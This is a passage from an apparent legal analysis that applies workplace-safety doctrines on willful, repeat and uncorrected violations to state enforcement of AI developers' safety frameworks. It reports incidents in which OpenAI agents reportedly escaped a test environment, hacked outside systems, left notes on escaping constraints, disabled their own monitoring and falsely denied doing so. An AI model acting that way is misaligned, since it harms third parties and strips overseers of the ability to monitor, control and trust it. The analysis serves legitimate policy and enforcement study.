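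The letter and the opening of the complaint describe intrusions into computer systems but no injuries. The complaint also says that OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

### The laws and promises that officials cite

The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, telling it to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that push models toward advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not mention an AI safety law or OpenAI's framework. None of them represents California, so none could have enforced SB 53.

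California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites a Politico report that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

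SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below the act's reporting threshold. Senator Wiener thought it had been a mistake to veto SB 1047 and settle for the narrower law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

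The reporting threshold does not determine whether a breach was serious. For a loss of control, the threshold depends on actual injury, whereas OSHA classifies a violation by the harm it could have caused. For example, an employer who leaves an edge unguarded can commit a serious violation even if nobody falls.

When Bonta announced his unfair competition and nuisance lawsuit in November, he said the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That standard is much closer to OSHA's general duty clause than to a rule that developers must follow their own frameworks.

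Bonta may also be able to enforce a more specific promise. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If the agreement required the committee to review the unreleased model before the test, and the committee did not, the state would have a fairly simple claim under the agreement, though not under OpenAI's safety framework.

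### Whether it was a breach or only an accident

Under OSHA's manual, an accident does not by itself prove a violation, and a violation found afterward may be unrelated to the accident's cause. In one example, a fire breaks out near flammable materials, and a worker ignores a supervisor's instructions to use the exit, jumps out of a window and breaks a leg. An inspector can cite the employer for the fire hazard but not for the broken leg. For a framework breach, the state would similarly have to identify a promise that OpenAI broke before or during the attack.

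The public evidence does not yet establish which commitment, if any, OpenAI broke. The opening paragraphs of California's complaint do not name the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly violated. The obvious candidate is the Preparedness Framework's commitment to use misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the agents, not deploying them. The state could answer that running hundreds of agents for days is large-scale deployment, whatever the company calls it. The framework doesn't clearly settle the point.

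So far, the attack is strong evidence of a dangerous condition but weaker evidence of a framework breach. If the state proved that OpenAI had broken a promise to contain or monitor the agents, it would have a good argument that the breach was serious, because with the filters turned off, the closed environment was the main barrier between the agents and everyone else's computers.

OpenAI would have a better defense under OSHA's unmodified test. The agents were looking for test answers, so the most predictable harm was stolen data rather than physical injury. California's lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure and hospitals, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state would have to show that such harm was reasonably predictable, not just possible, once the agents reached the internet.

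The evidence of constructive knowledge is stronger. The multistate letter, citing press reports, says that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some tests. It also says that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. NPR reported that the company had admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

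If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI could probably have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence, even if nobody there knew that the agents had escaped. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. That may make OpenAI look less unusual, but a diligent company would be looking for a danger that the whole industry knows about.

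## Deciding whether a breach was willful

A developer can commit a serious breach without realizing it, if reasonable diligence would have revealed the danger. To show that the breach was also willful, an enforcer needs evidence of what people at the company actually knew, or of how little they cared. In workplace law, willfulness raises the maximum penalty tenfold.

California's and New York's AI acts have no separate class for willful violations, although a judge could consider a developer's state of mind as part of "severity." Workplace-safety law has five decades of decisions on willfulness. Many involve companies that thought they had complied, or that preferred their own precautions to the required ones, and AI developers are likely to defend themselves on both grounds.

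### Intentional disregard and plain indifference

An employer shows intentional disregard if it knows what the law requires and knowingly does something else. It shows plain indifference if it cares so little about safety that it would have acted the same way had it known the law. OSHA's manual gives the example of an employer that sends workers into a deep, unprotected trench containing a hazardous atmosphere without inspecting the trench.

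Both routes require more than the knowledge that makes a violation serious, such as a manager's knowledge that an edge is unguarded. In a 1993 decision about Caterpillar, the Review Commission said that willfulness also involves "a heightened awareness of the illegality of the conduct or conditions." If the employer did not know the rule, OSHA must prove disregard so reckless that one can infer the employer would have ignored the rule even if it had known it. *Processing Significant and Novel Enforcement Cases* (2022), a directive for OSHA's San Francisco region, quotes this test in full. Neither carelessness nor a sincere effort that only partly works meets the test.

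In *The Ensign-Bickford Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1983), Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, found a reason for this limit in the statute itself. He pointed out that a violation is serious only if the employer knew of it or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a serious violation already involves at least negligence. If negligence were also enough for willfulness, nearly every serious violation would be willful.

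The Trinity Industries case shows that a company can intentionally disregard a rule while meaning well. In 1983 Trinity found that average noise levels at its plant in Jacksonville, Florida, were high enough to trigger OSHA's hearing rules, which required monitoring and yearly hearing tests. Its safety director knew about the rules, but the company skipped the monitoring and tests and instead made its production workers wear hearing protection all the time, which it considered a better program. The Review Commission decided that Trinity had acted in good faith and that its workers were largely protected, so it classed the violation as other-than-serious.

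The federal appeals court in Atlanta reversed that decision and found the violation willful. Judge Hatchett explained in *Reich v. Trinity Industries Inc* (1994) that a company's sincere belief that "its own policy is wiser" does not excuse it from obeying the law. Trinity could have asked OSHA for a variance, but it did not apply until about two months after the citation.

An AI developer that swaps a promised outside evaluation for an internal one would be in much the same position as Trinity. If it knows that its framework requires the outside evaluation, skipping it is intentional disregard, even if the developer sincerely and correctly believes that its own staff test models better than anyone else can. The developer has less excuse than Trinity did, because it can change its framework without asking the government.

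The leading case on plain indifference involves a corn-processing plant in Decatur, Illinois. In April 1989 Ken Page, a safety engineer at A.E. Staley Manufacturing, audited the plant and found exposed wires and uncovered electrical boxes in areas where combustible dust could explode. He wrote that one building had "literally gone to hell in a handbasket" and recommended an audit of the whole plant. According to Page, his supervisor passed the findings to a vice president, who replied that another project had priority. The supervisor told Page not to distribute the report because "the legal department would crucify us." Another auditor then rewrote the report, toning down the language and leaving out hundreds of specific violations.

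A major dust explosion and fire followed in May 1989. A year later an employee died of asphyxiation, and OSHA inspected the plant that July. Its inspectors found the same kinds of unsafe equipment that Page had found, often in the same places. The Review Commission eventually counted 89 willful violations of the electrical standard. In *A.E. Staley Manufacturing Co. v. Secretary of Labor*, Judge Garland (2002) upheld that result.

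Staley objected that no manager had known about the particular wires and boxes OSHA cited. Garland replied that plain indifference can substitute for such knowledge. Otherwise, he wrote, a company could escape a willful finding by literally blindfolding its safety inspectors. This matters for AI because many breaches would be omissions. An enforcer may never be able to show that an executive knew about a particular gap in a model's monitoring, but it may be able to show that the company had received repeated warnings about similar gaps.

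An indifferent employer can also commit a willful violation without knowing the rule. Parker Poe (2018) describes the case of Martin Mechanical Contractors, where a worker without fall protection died after falling through an unguarded skylight. The company argued that the violation could not be willful because the foreman did not know what the fall-protection rule required. The appeals court rejected this argument because the lack of precautions showed reckless disregard for the crew's safety. OSHA also finds plain indifference when managers know about a requirement but make little effort to communicate it to lower-level supervisors and employees. An AI company whose executives signed a framework that its engineers had never seen could fall into this category.

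### When some effort was enough

The Dayton Tire case shows how much evidence it takes to prove plain indifference. The company's plant in Oklahoma City had to follow a rule meant to stop machines from starting up while someone is servicing them. The rule requires more training for workers who service machines than for workers who only operate them. When the rule came out in 1989, Dayton's safety manager decided that the company's employees only operated machines, because a contractor did the servicing. His successor, Kelley Mattocks, reviewed that decision in 1992 and kept it.

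The decision was wrong, and Mattocks had several chances to discover this. Employees questioned their classification after a training session. The parent company's safety director asked all its plants to revisit their practices. An OSHA hygienist who toured the plant said she raised concerns. In October 1993 a worker died after a machine activated unexpectedly, and the next month an OSHA inspector discussed alleged violations with Mattocks. Mattocks had asked supervisors whether anyone's job had changed, and she reviewed the rule again after the death, but she still concluded that the plant complied.

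OSHA alleged 107 willful violations by Dayton Tire and proposed about $7.5 million in penalties. An administrative law judge found 37 violations willful and set the total at $518,000. The Review Commission ruled that all the violations it upheld were willful and raised the total to $1.975 million. The appeals court in Washington overturned the willful finding. Judge Brown wrote in *Dayton Tire v. Secretary of Labor* (2012) that Mattocks "could have done more," but "she did not do nothing." The Commission later reclassified 99 violations as serious and cut the penalty to $197,500, according to Safety News Alert.

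The court's standard was generous, since Mattocks never made her own full assessment of the jobs, even after a man had died. A cautious lawyer could conclude that even a short, shallow review helps a company avoid a willful finding. Staley had tried a similar defense, pointing to its 26 safety committees. But the plant-wide committee had no power to order repairs, the others held only about half their scheduled meetings, and many members had resigned because nothing got fixed. Garland treated the committees as further evidence of indifference. A developer whose safety board rarely met, or could not delay a release, should expect the same treatment.

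### Whether a bad motive matters

In the 1970s, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a willful violation required more than a knowing choice. The dispute began with a trench that collapsed in January 1972 and killed an employee of Frank Irey, Jr., Inc. Judge Weis, writing for the Third Circuit in *Frank Irey, Jr., Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, held that the Review Commission had used the wrong definition of "willful" and that the term required defiance of the law, or "obstinate refusal to comply." When the case returned to the Commission, it called this definition "restrictive" in *Frank Irey, Jr., Inc* and read it as requiring malicious intent.

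The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Intercounty Construction* (1975), which also involved a trench that an employer had not shored up. It held that willfulness did not require malice. The company had knowingly chosen not to follow the rule, and that made the violation willful even if the company honestly believed the trench was safe.

Most other courts agreed with the Fourth Circuit. In *Cedar Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1978), both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to settle the conflict, but the judges saw only "a difference in emphasis." They reasoned that an employer that intentionally disregards a rule could well be called obstinate. They could easily avoid choosing a side because three earlier inspections of Cedar's trenches had each led to citations, its managers admitted knowing the trench rules, and nobody had sloped or shored the trench where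 a worker died.

The definitions would produce different results for a company like Trinity, which was neither malicious nor defiant. AI developers would often resemble Trinity, since most say they take safety seriously and some have designed elaborate safeguards of their own. OSHA now tells inspectors that a violation can be willful without a bad purpose. An AI law should adopt the same rule, because if good intentions excused a known breach, a developer would have to follow its framework only when it agreed with it.

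### The honest mistake about what the rule means

Good intentions don't excuse a known violation. Under the *Caterpillar* test, however, an employer is not willful if it reasonably believed, in good faith, that its conduct was legal. The test helped Dayton Tire, which thought the stricter training rule did not cover its employees. Brown wrote that even a persistent difference over interpretation is not willfulness. She also criticized the Review Commission for resolving the dispute with rulings issued after the citation, which Dayton could not have known about when it made its choice.

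It can be hard to tell whether a company misread a rule or disagreed with it, and the judges in Trinity's case split on this question. Judge Paul Roney, dissenting, noted that the company thought hearing tests served only to find workers who needed protection. Because it was already protecting everyone, it concluded that the tests were redundant and that it did not have to comply literally. Roney considered this a sincere misreading. Hatchett, in the majority, thought that Trinity understood the rule and had decided to do something else. The majority's view fits the evidence better, because the safety director admitted that the company knew the tests were required and chose not to perform them.

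For an AI developer, the distinction would depend on what its staff wrote at the time. Staff who wrote that a safeguard didn't apply to models like theirs were making a claim about what the framework means, whereas staff who wrote that it wasn't worth the delay were deciding to break the framework.

### Safeco and SuperValu

Outside workplace law, two Supreme Court decisions differ on how much protection an unclear rule provides. The earlier one, *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), concerned credit reports. Federal law requires an insurer to notify a customer if a credit report leads to an "increase" in the customer's charge. Safeco did not notify new customers, because it thought a first-time price could not be an increase over anything. The Court held that Safeco had misread the law, but not recklessly.

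The Supreme Court first decided that a willful violation of the credit-reporting law includes a reckless one. A company is reckless only if its reading of the law carries a substantially greater risk of breaking it than a merely careless reading would. Safeco's reading was wrong but had some basis in the text, and a trial judge had accepted it. No appeals court had ruled on the question, and the Federal Trade Commission had given no authoritative guidance. The Court added in a footnote that when a company's reading is objectively reasonable, its private beliefs do not matter, so bad faith cannot make the violation willful.

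Government health programs asked retail pharmacies to report their "usual and customary" prices in their claims. In *SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers alleged that pharmacies reported their full prices while knowing that their discounted prices were the usual ones. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects "Objectively Reasonable" Defense To False Claims Act Liability* reports that the lower courts ruled for the pharmacies. Following *Safeco*, the appeals court held that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and the pharmacies' reading was reasonable, so their actual beliefs were irrelevant.

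The Supreme Court disagreed. Bradley's *SuperValu* (2023) explains that a company that believes its claim is false can have the state of mind the False Claims Act requires, even if a lawyer can find a reasonable reading under which the claim is true. The test is what the company knew and believed when it submitted the claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement*, so a reading it adopts later for its defense does not help.

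Each decision interprets a particular federal statute, so neither would bind a California judge applying the state's AI act. They are still useful as alternative models for deciding willfulness. Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside safety test before any "major" release. The developer ships an update without the test and later argues that the update was not major.

| What the developer believed at release | Workplace test | *Safeco* | *SuperValu* |
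|---|---|---|---|
| The update wasn't major, and that reading was reasonable | Not willful | Not reckless | Not knowing |
| The update was major, though a court might accept the other reading | Probably willful | Not reckless | Knowing |
| Nobody considered the question, though the lenient reading was reasonable | Willful only if the company would not have cared | Not reckless | Depends on whether people ignored a serious risk or avoided finding out |
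| The update wasn't major, but that reading was unreasonable | The good-faith defense fails, but OSHA must still prove disregard or indifference | Possibly reckless | An honest belief helps the developer |

The second row matters most. If a developer thinks it is breaking its framework but sees that the wording leaves room for an argument, its breach is not willful under *Safeco*. That result makes some sense when the government wrote the unclear rule, because people should be able to rely on any fair reading of a law. It makes much less sense when the developer wrote the rule, because it could draft a vague promise, take public credit for the strict reading and later defend itself with the lenient one.

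*Safeco* also assumes that the company had nobody to ask, but a developer puzzled by its own framework does have someone to ask. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, if internal messages showed that OpenAI staff thought the missing safeguards were mandatory, those messages could decide the case under *SuperValu*, while *Safeco* would still protect OpenAI if its reading was reasonable.

Making private beliefs so important might lead companies to discourage staff from writing down their concerns. An engineer who writes "I think this violates our framework" may be wrong, or may have seen only part of the evidence, but the message could still become the main evidence in a lawsuit. The workplace test reduces this problem because it depends on what the company as a whole believed and whether that belief was reasonable. It is the best of the three tests for AI frameworks because it protects a company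 that honestly misread its framework, but not one that only pretends it did.

The Court in *Safeco* left open whether following a lawyer's advice in good faith would protect a company. Following such advice should not automatically protect a developer. Advice about what a framework means is reliable only if the lawyer has the relevant facts, and a company that never told its lawyer what the drafters intended could hardly claim to have relied on the advice.

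### Whose knowledge counts

Workplace law usually judges what a company believed by what its supervisors believed, and it also relies on supervisors in deciding whether a violation is serious. In Staley's case, the supervisor read the engineer's handwritten report and told the vice president about it, and the engineer described his findings in detail to the plant staff. The company still argued that the report had not made it more aware of the danger, because the plant staff never received the report itself. Garland rejected the argument, observing that the report would have circulated more widely if the supervisor had not suppressed it.

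It may be hard to say who counts as a supervisor at an AI company. Job titles are a poor guide, since a senior researcher may manage nobody and still decide when a test is finished. Under OSHA's San Francisco directive, inspectors are to find out whether a manager can stop work and get hazards corrected, which suggests a better test. By that standard, the people whose knowledge should count are those who can halt a training run, delay a release or restore a disabled safeguard.

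Under the directive, inspectors establish state of mind by interviewing managers and witnesses early, before they have time to think about protecting themselves or their employer, and by repeatedly asking why. If a manager knew that a valve was leaking, for instance, the inspector asks why nobody fixed it and why the crew kept working. State attorneys general usually reach an AI company months later, after lawyers have prepared everyone, so they would have to rely more on messages and meeting notes from the time of the decision.

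An employer can answer that the violation was the fault of a worker who broke its rules. This defense, called unpreventable employee misconduct, has four elements, and the employer must prove all of them:

- It had a work rule that would have prevented the violation.
- It communicated the rule effectively to its workers.
- It took reasonable steps to discover violations.
- It enforced the rule when it found them.

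Suppose an engineer at an AI company switches off a misuse filter to speed up a product demonstration and forgets to turn it back on. The company would have a decent defense if it had forbidden this, trained its engineers, checked the filters every day and disciplined people who had done it before. If engineers regularly switched filters off before demonstrations and nobody objected, the written rule would help the company's defense very little.

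The defense is harder to prove when the rule-breaker is a supervisor, because a supervisor's disobedience suggests that the company did not take its own rule seriously. But if the only supervisor who knew about a violation was the one committing it, several appeals courts don't let OSHA attribute the violation to the company unless OSHA also shows that the company could have foreseen the misconduct. That limit makes sense for a rogue engineer, but it should not help a company whose chief executive personally approves a breach, because the company then has no one else to blame.

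### When management overrules the safety team

Staff who evaluate risks will sometimes recommend a delay that executives reject. Whether a resulting breach is willful depends on why they rejected it. The disagreement alone does not make the breach willful, because safety teams can be wrong about the danger or about the framework.

Suppose a safety team reports that a new model has crossed a threshold and that the framework requires stronger security before release. If the executives accept this but release the model because a competitor is about to launch, the breach is clearly intentional disregard. If they release it because they think their existing security is better than what the framework describes, they are repeating Trinity's argument and should lose for the same reason.

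Rejecting an OSHA inspector's opinion, however, did not make Dayton Tire's safety manager willful, and Brown cited an earlier decision that an employer may hold a good-faith view that differs from the government's. Executives may likewise reject their own experts' conclusion that a model crossed the threshold, if they do so honestly and with some basis. The executives' case would be much stronger if they had examined the test results and recorded their reasons before the release.

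The executives would be in a weaker position if they had asked for the advice and then ignored it. Garland relied on a case in which an employer had rejected the recommendations of "the very person" it had asked to make them. Removing the bad news from the safety team's report would be worse still, because it would suggest that the executives understood the news and did not want a record of it.

If every internal warning counted as evidence of willfulness, companies might stop looking for problems. OSHA tries to avoid this by not normally using an employer's voluntary safety audits to prove willfulness, provided the employer promptly corrects any hazard it finds and protects workers in the meantime. A similar policy would suit AI developers. A company that found a breach through its own tests would not face a willful charge because of those tests if it fixed the breach quickly, but it would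 if it did nothing about the results.

The policy would need one change because many tests at AI companies are not voluntary. Companies promise them in their safety frameworks and are legally required to keep those promises. An enforcer needs the results to prove a breach at all, but it could still decline to treat them as evidence of willfulness when the developer had responded promptly.

### When an AI agent breaks the rule

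The law on whose knowledge counts assumes that a person broke the rule. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. If OpenAI's framework had required that monitoring, an enforcer would need to know whether the agents' conduct could make the company's breach willful.

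The agent could be treated like a supervisor, since it had some authority to act for the company, changed the monitoring, and may have produced reasoning that showed it was aware of the rule. Contract law attributes the acts of software to the business that uses it, so a company can be bound by an order that its system placed automatically. But willfulness requires a state of mind as well as an act, and no workplace decision treats a machine's output as the employer's awareness that it was breaking the law. It would also be odd to attribute the agent's awareness to the company when the agent had concealed the act from everyone who could have stopped it.

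Treating the agent like equipment works better. When a press starts unexpectedly and injures someone, OSHA asks whether the employer knew this could happen and what it did about it. On this approach, willfulness depends on what the company's people knew and did, not on the agent's intent. Those people include whoever set the agent's permissions, received earlier warnings and decided how to respond.

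The first time an agent weakens its own monitoring, the breach would rarely be willful, though it might be serious if a diligent company would have tested for that possibility. The analysis changes once a manager learns what happened. OSHA's manual describes an employer that knows its unguarded presses have caused near misses and amputations and has done nothing to fix them. A developer that knew its agents could weaken their own monitoring and left the same permissions in place would show the same plain indifference.

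The earlier warning can come from a different kind of failure. The dust explosions at Staley's plant did not come from faulty wiring, but they still put the company on notice that dust was dangerous there. A developer should likewise treat an agent's evasion of one control as a warning that it may evade others. How far this extends is debatable, since seeing one model guess a password does not put a company on notice of everything a later model might do.

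OpenAI's disclosure would count both for and against it in any later case. It shows that the company investigated and told the public, which plainly indifferent companies rarely do. But after the disclosure, OpenAI could not say that it was unaware of the problem. Under the generous standard in Dayton Tire's case, OpenAI could probably avoid a willful finding by making a real attempt to prevent a recurrence, even if the attempt failed.

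The misconduct defense fits agents less well. A developer could say that it had told the agent not to touch the monitoring, checked its logs and withdrawn its access after a violation, which roughly matches the four elements. But a developer can redesign its agent and choose what it is able to do, which an employer cannot do with a disobedient worker. If the agent could change the monitoring, somebody had given it that access or failed to block it. A developer that relied on an instruction when it could have used a technical barrier should find the defense hard to prove. It would also struggle with the third element if its only way to discover violations was a monitor that the agent could weaken.

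The same approach applies to the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of an escape, but ignoring a sign is very different from missing one. Missing a sign is negligence, which could support a serious classification. If people with the power to stop the test saw the signs and let it continue anyway, the state would have the start of a case that the breach was willful.

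### Scales with more steps

Dayton Tire's penalty fell by 90 percent because its conduct dropped one class, from willful to serious. By the end, nobody disputed that its safety manager had been less careful than she should have been, but workplace law had no class between serious and willful for a company that had ignored several warnings. Two other federal schemes divide the same range of conduct into more classes.

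HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has four penalty tiers. The lowest covers an organization that did not know about the violation and could not have known with reasonable diligence. The next, called reasonable cause, covers an organization that knew or should have known but was not willfully neglectful. The top two cover willful neglect, which means a conscious, intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. The lower of these applies if the organization corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it, and the higher applies if it does not. Before adjustment for inflation, the minimum penalties for each violation are $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000.

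Federal mine-safety regulations use five levels of negligence, which add between zero points (no negligence) and 50 (reckless disregard) to a score that helps determine the penalty. The three levels in between apply when a mine operator knew or should have known about the violation, and depend on whether there were considerable mitigating circumstances (10 points), some (20) or none (35). Mitigating circumstances include steps the operator took to prevent or correct the hazard. Reckless disregard means that the operator did not show even the slightest care.

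The table matches the three schemes approximately, since each defines its terms differently.

| The company's conduct | Workplace law | HIPAA | Mine safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not have known with reasonable diligence | Not serious | Did not know | No negligence |
| Should have known, but took real steps to prevent the problem | Serious | Reasonable cause | Low or moderate negligence |
| Should have known and has no good excuse | Serious | Usually reasonable cause | High negligence |
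| Consciously or recklessly ignored its duty | Willful | Willful neglect, with a lower tier for prompt correction | High negligence or reckless disregard |

The mine-safety scale would have fit Dayton Tire's conduct best. A judge could have given the company some credit for its inquiries without treating it like an employer that had never been warned. A finer scale also reduces the risk in each classification, because moving one step changes the penalty by less.

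The extra steps at the lower end would be the hardest to apply to AI developers. To separate low from moderate negligence, a judge has to know what a careful company would have done, and AI developers have not agreed on that. Willful neglect is easier to identify, because the developer's own warnings, messages and test results can show that it knew about its duty and ignored it. HIPAA's tiers are therefore a better model for now, especially because they distinguish a blameless company from a careless one, while California's dropped tiers put both in the "unknowing" row.

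HIPAA's reward for prompt correction would need an exception for harm that nobody can undo, such as the theft of a model's weights.

### "Willful" in Florida's lawsuit

"Willful" can describe much less blameworthy conduct under other laws. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, a complaint filed in June 2026, Florida's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and reliability. The state also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls his "reckless and willful conduct." It alleges that he disregarded risks to human life and personally chose which features went into production.

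Florida sued under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The act counts a violation as willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. "Should have known" describes negligence, and OSHA could not call a violation willful on evidence of negligence alone.

So if a Florida court found that OpenAI had willfully deceived its users, that would not establish that the company had consciously disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to it. It also would not show that OpenAI had willfully broken its safety framework, because the Florida act concerns unfair and deceptive practices. The Supreme Court said in *Safeco* that "willfully" is a "word of many meanings." A legislature that adds a willful class to an AI law should define the term in the text, or the parties to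 the first major case will spend much of their time arguing about what it means.

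## Deciding whether a breach is a repeat or was left uncorrected

A company can commit a repeat violation even if it sincerely tried to comply. The classification depends on whether OSHA has caught the company doing much the same thing before.

A breach counts as a repeat or a failure to abate only if an earlier case has ended. No state has yet won a case against an AI developer for breaking its safety framework, so no developer would initially fall into a penalty tier for repeat offenders.

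### One earlier violation, much like the new one

The modern test comes from OSHRC's *Potlatch Corporation* (1979). In February 1975 OSHA cited a sawmill for failing to label electrical boxes, transformers and other equipment. The owner, Potlatch, did not contest the citation, so it became final. That November an inspector found unlabeled push buttons on the control console of another machine. Potlatch admitted the violation but argued that it was not a repeat, because the first citation mostly concerned equipment that supplied power and the second concerned buttons that controlled a machine.

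The Review Commission ruled against Potlatch. It held that a violation is a repeat if, when it occurred, there was already a final order against the same employer for at least one substantially similar violation.

OSHA can usually make an initial case that two violations are similar by showing that the employer broke the same standard both times. The employer then has to show that the violations were different. That is hard if the standard is specific, like the rule about labeling a sawmill's electrical equipment, and much easier if it is general. One construction standard required "appropriate personal protective equipment" in hazardous conditions. OSHA had used it against employers whose workers lacked safety belts at heights and against one whose workers lacked seat belts in an earthmoving vehicle, though the dangers were different. OSHA's manual gives a simpler example, in which an employer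 fails to require safety shoes and later fails to require hard hats.

Violations of different standards can still be similar. The Commission imagined two employees painting from an unguarded scaffold 20 feet up, then using the same scaffold to change light bulbs. A construction standard covers the painting and a general-industry standard covers changing the bulbs, but the workers could fall from the scaffold during either job.

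The two violations don't have to call for the same remedy either. In the Third Circuit's *UHS of Westwood Pembroke Inc v. OSHRC* (2023), a psychiatric hospital had failed to protect its staff from violent patients, years after a similar violation at another facility owned by the same company. The company argued that the two cases called for different precautions, but the court upheld the repeat classification because the hazards were substantially similar.

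In *Potlatch*, Commissioner Barnako dissented in part. He wanted to ask what the first citation gave the employer notice to look for, and he doubted that a citation about power panels gave Potlatch notice to check the buttons on a production machine. He would also have given employers a defense if they had taken reasonable steps after the first citation to find and remove similar hazards. Without that defense, he argued, they would have little incentive to try. The majority would consider such efforts only when setting the penalty amount.

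The Commission later moved toward Barnako's defense. In *Secretary of Labor v. Angelica Textile Services, Inc* (2018), it classed a laundry's alleged repeat violations as serious instead. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the decision lets an employer rebut similarity by showing that it "actively sought out and eliminated similar hazards" after the first violation. But an employer would be unwise to rely on the decision. The laundry went bankrupt during OSHA's appeal, and the appeals court held that the case was moot and suggested that the Commission vacate its decision, as NASP's *Decision Re-opens Definition of ‘Repeat’* reports.

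### Why a repeat doesn't have to be deliberate

Three years before *Potlatch*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had set a much stricter test for repeat violations in *Bethlehem Steel Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1976). The case began at a California shipyard, where an inspector found a pump and air hoses blocking a passageway on a Navy tanker. Less than three months later, another inspector found hoses and welding leads blocking passageways on a Coast Guard ship. OSHA called the second violation a repeat and proposed a $60 penalty.

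The court cut the penalty to $30. It reasoned that "repeatedly" ordinarily means constantly or frequently, so two violations could never be enough. The employer also had to be "flaunting" the law, by which the court meant openly disregarding it. The judges inferred this second requirement from the penalties, because Congress had set the same maximum for repeat and willful violations, ten times the maximum for a serious one. OSHA had to show conduct flagrant enough to suggest willfulness, but it did not have to prove what the employer was thinking. Flagrancy depended on such things as the number of violations, how close together they were and how hard the employer had tried to prevent them.

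Most other courts rejected this approach, and the Eleventh Circuit's *D & S Grading Company, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (1990) listed several of their decisions. The Fourth Circuit reasoned in 1978 that Congress added "repeatedly" to reach employers who kept breaking the law, but not willfully.

The Third Circuit itself replaced the *Bethlehem Steel* test with the *Potlatch* test in *Reich v. D.M. Sabia Company* (1996), after Congress amended the penalties in 1990 to set a minimum for willful violations but none for repeats. The case concerned a masonry contractor whose scaffolds lacked guardrails. OSHA had cited the company for the same or similar violations in 1974, 1985 and 1991, and did so again in 1993. Under the *Bethlehem Steel* test, the Review Commission had found no flaunting and assessed only $1,000. The court restored a $4,000 penalty. It relied partly on deference to the agency's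 reading of the statute, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, but the 1990 amendment supports the same result without it.

An AI law with a willful class should follow *Potlatch* too. If a repeat also required open disregard of the law, the repeat class would cover few developers that the willful class didn't already cover.

### How far back the record goes

The Occupational Safety and Health Act doesn't limit how old an earlier violation can be and still count toward a repeat, and under *Potlatch* the time between violations affects only the size of the penalty. But OSHA has set limits by policy. In the 1970s it counted only violations of the identical standard, within one area office's territory and within three years of the final order, according to the National Safety Council. It later expanded the territory to the region and then the whole country, began counting substantially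 similar violations, and lengthened the period to five years. Under the current manual, the five years run from the final order or the final deadline for correcting the problem, whichever is later.

The Second Circuit considered whether the look-back period binds OSHA in *Triumph Constr. Corp. v. Sec'y of Labor* (2018). After an excavation caved in and injured a worker in August 2014, OSHA cited the contractor, Triumph, for a repeat violation because of similar citations in 2009 and 2011. Triumph argued that OSHA's manual allowed it to look back only three years. The two sides disagreed about whether OSHA had extended the period to five years in 2010 or 2015, but the court did not need to decide because it held that the manual was only a guide. It upheld the $25,000 penalty.

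Legislators who want a firm limit for AI developers should therefore put it in the statute. They should not shorten a five-year limit just because it would cover many generations of models. A company may have retired the model involved in an old breach while keeping the managers and testing procedures that caused it.

### Fixed and broken again, or never fixed

Suppose OSHA cites a factory for a saw with no guard and orders it to install one by June 1. If the guard is still missing in July, the factory has failed to abate the violation. If the factory installs the guard on time but removes it in August, it has committed a repeat violation.

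For a failure to abate, OSHA charges a daily penalty for each calendar day from the day after the deadline to the day before the new inspection, usually up to a limit of 30 days. OSHA can reduce or drop the daily penalty if the employer made a good-faith effort and reasonably believed that it had fully corrected the problem. It can also reduce the daily penalty for partial correction, for example by 60 percent if the employer has fixed three of five cited instances.

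Some violations end by themselves. Barnako gave the example of a worker who fails to attach a safety belt, a violation that stops when the worker attaches it. A similar lapse next month is therefore a new violation. AI breaches divide in much the same way. A developer that keeps a model in use without a promised filter is committing a continuing breach, while one that skips a test before one release and again before the next is closer to the worker who lapses twice.

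### BP's Texas City refinery

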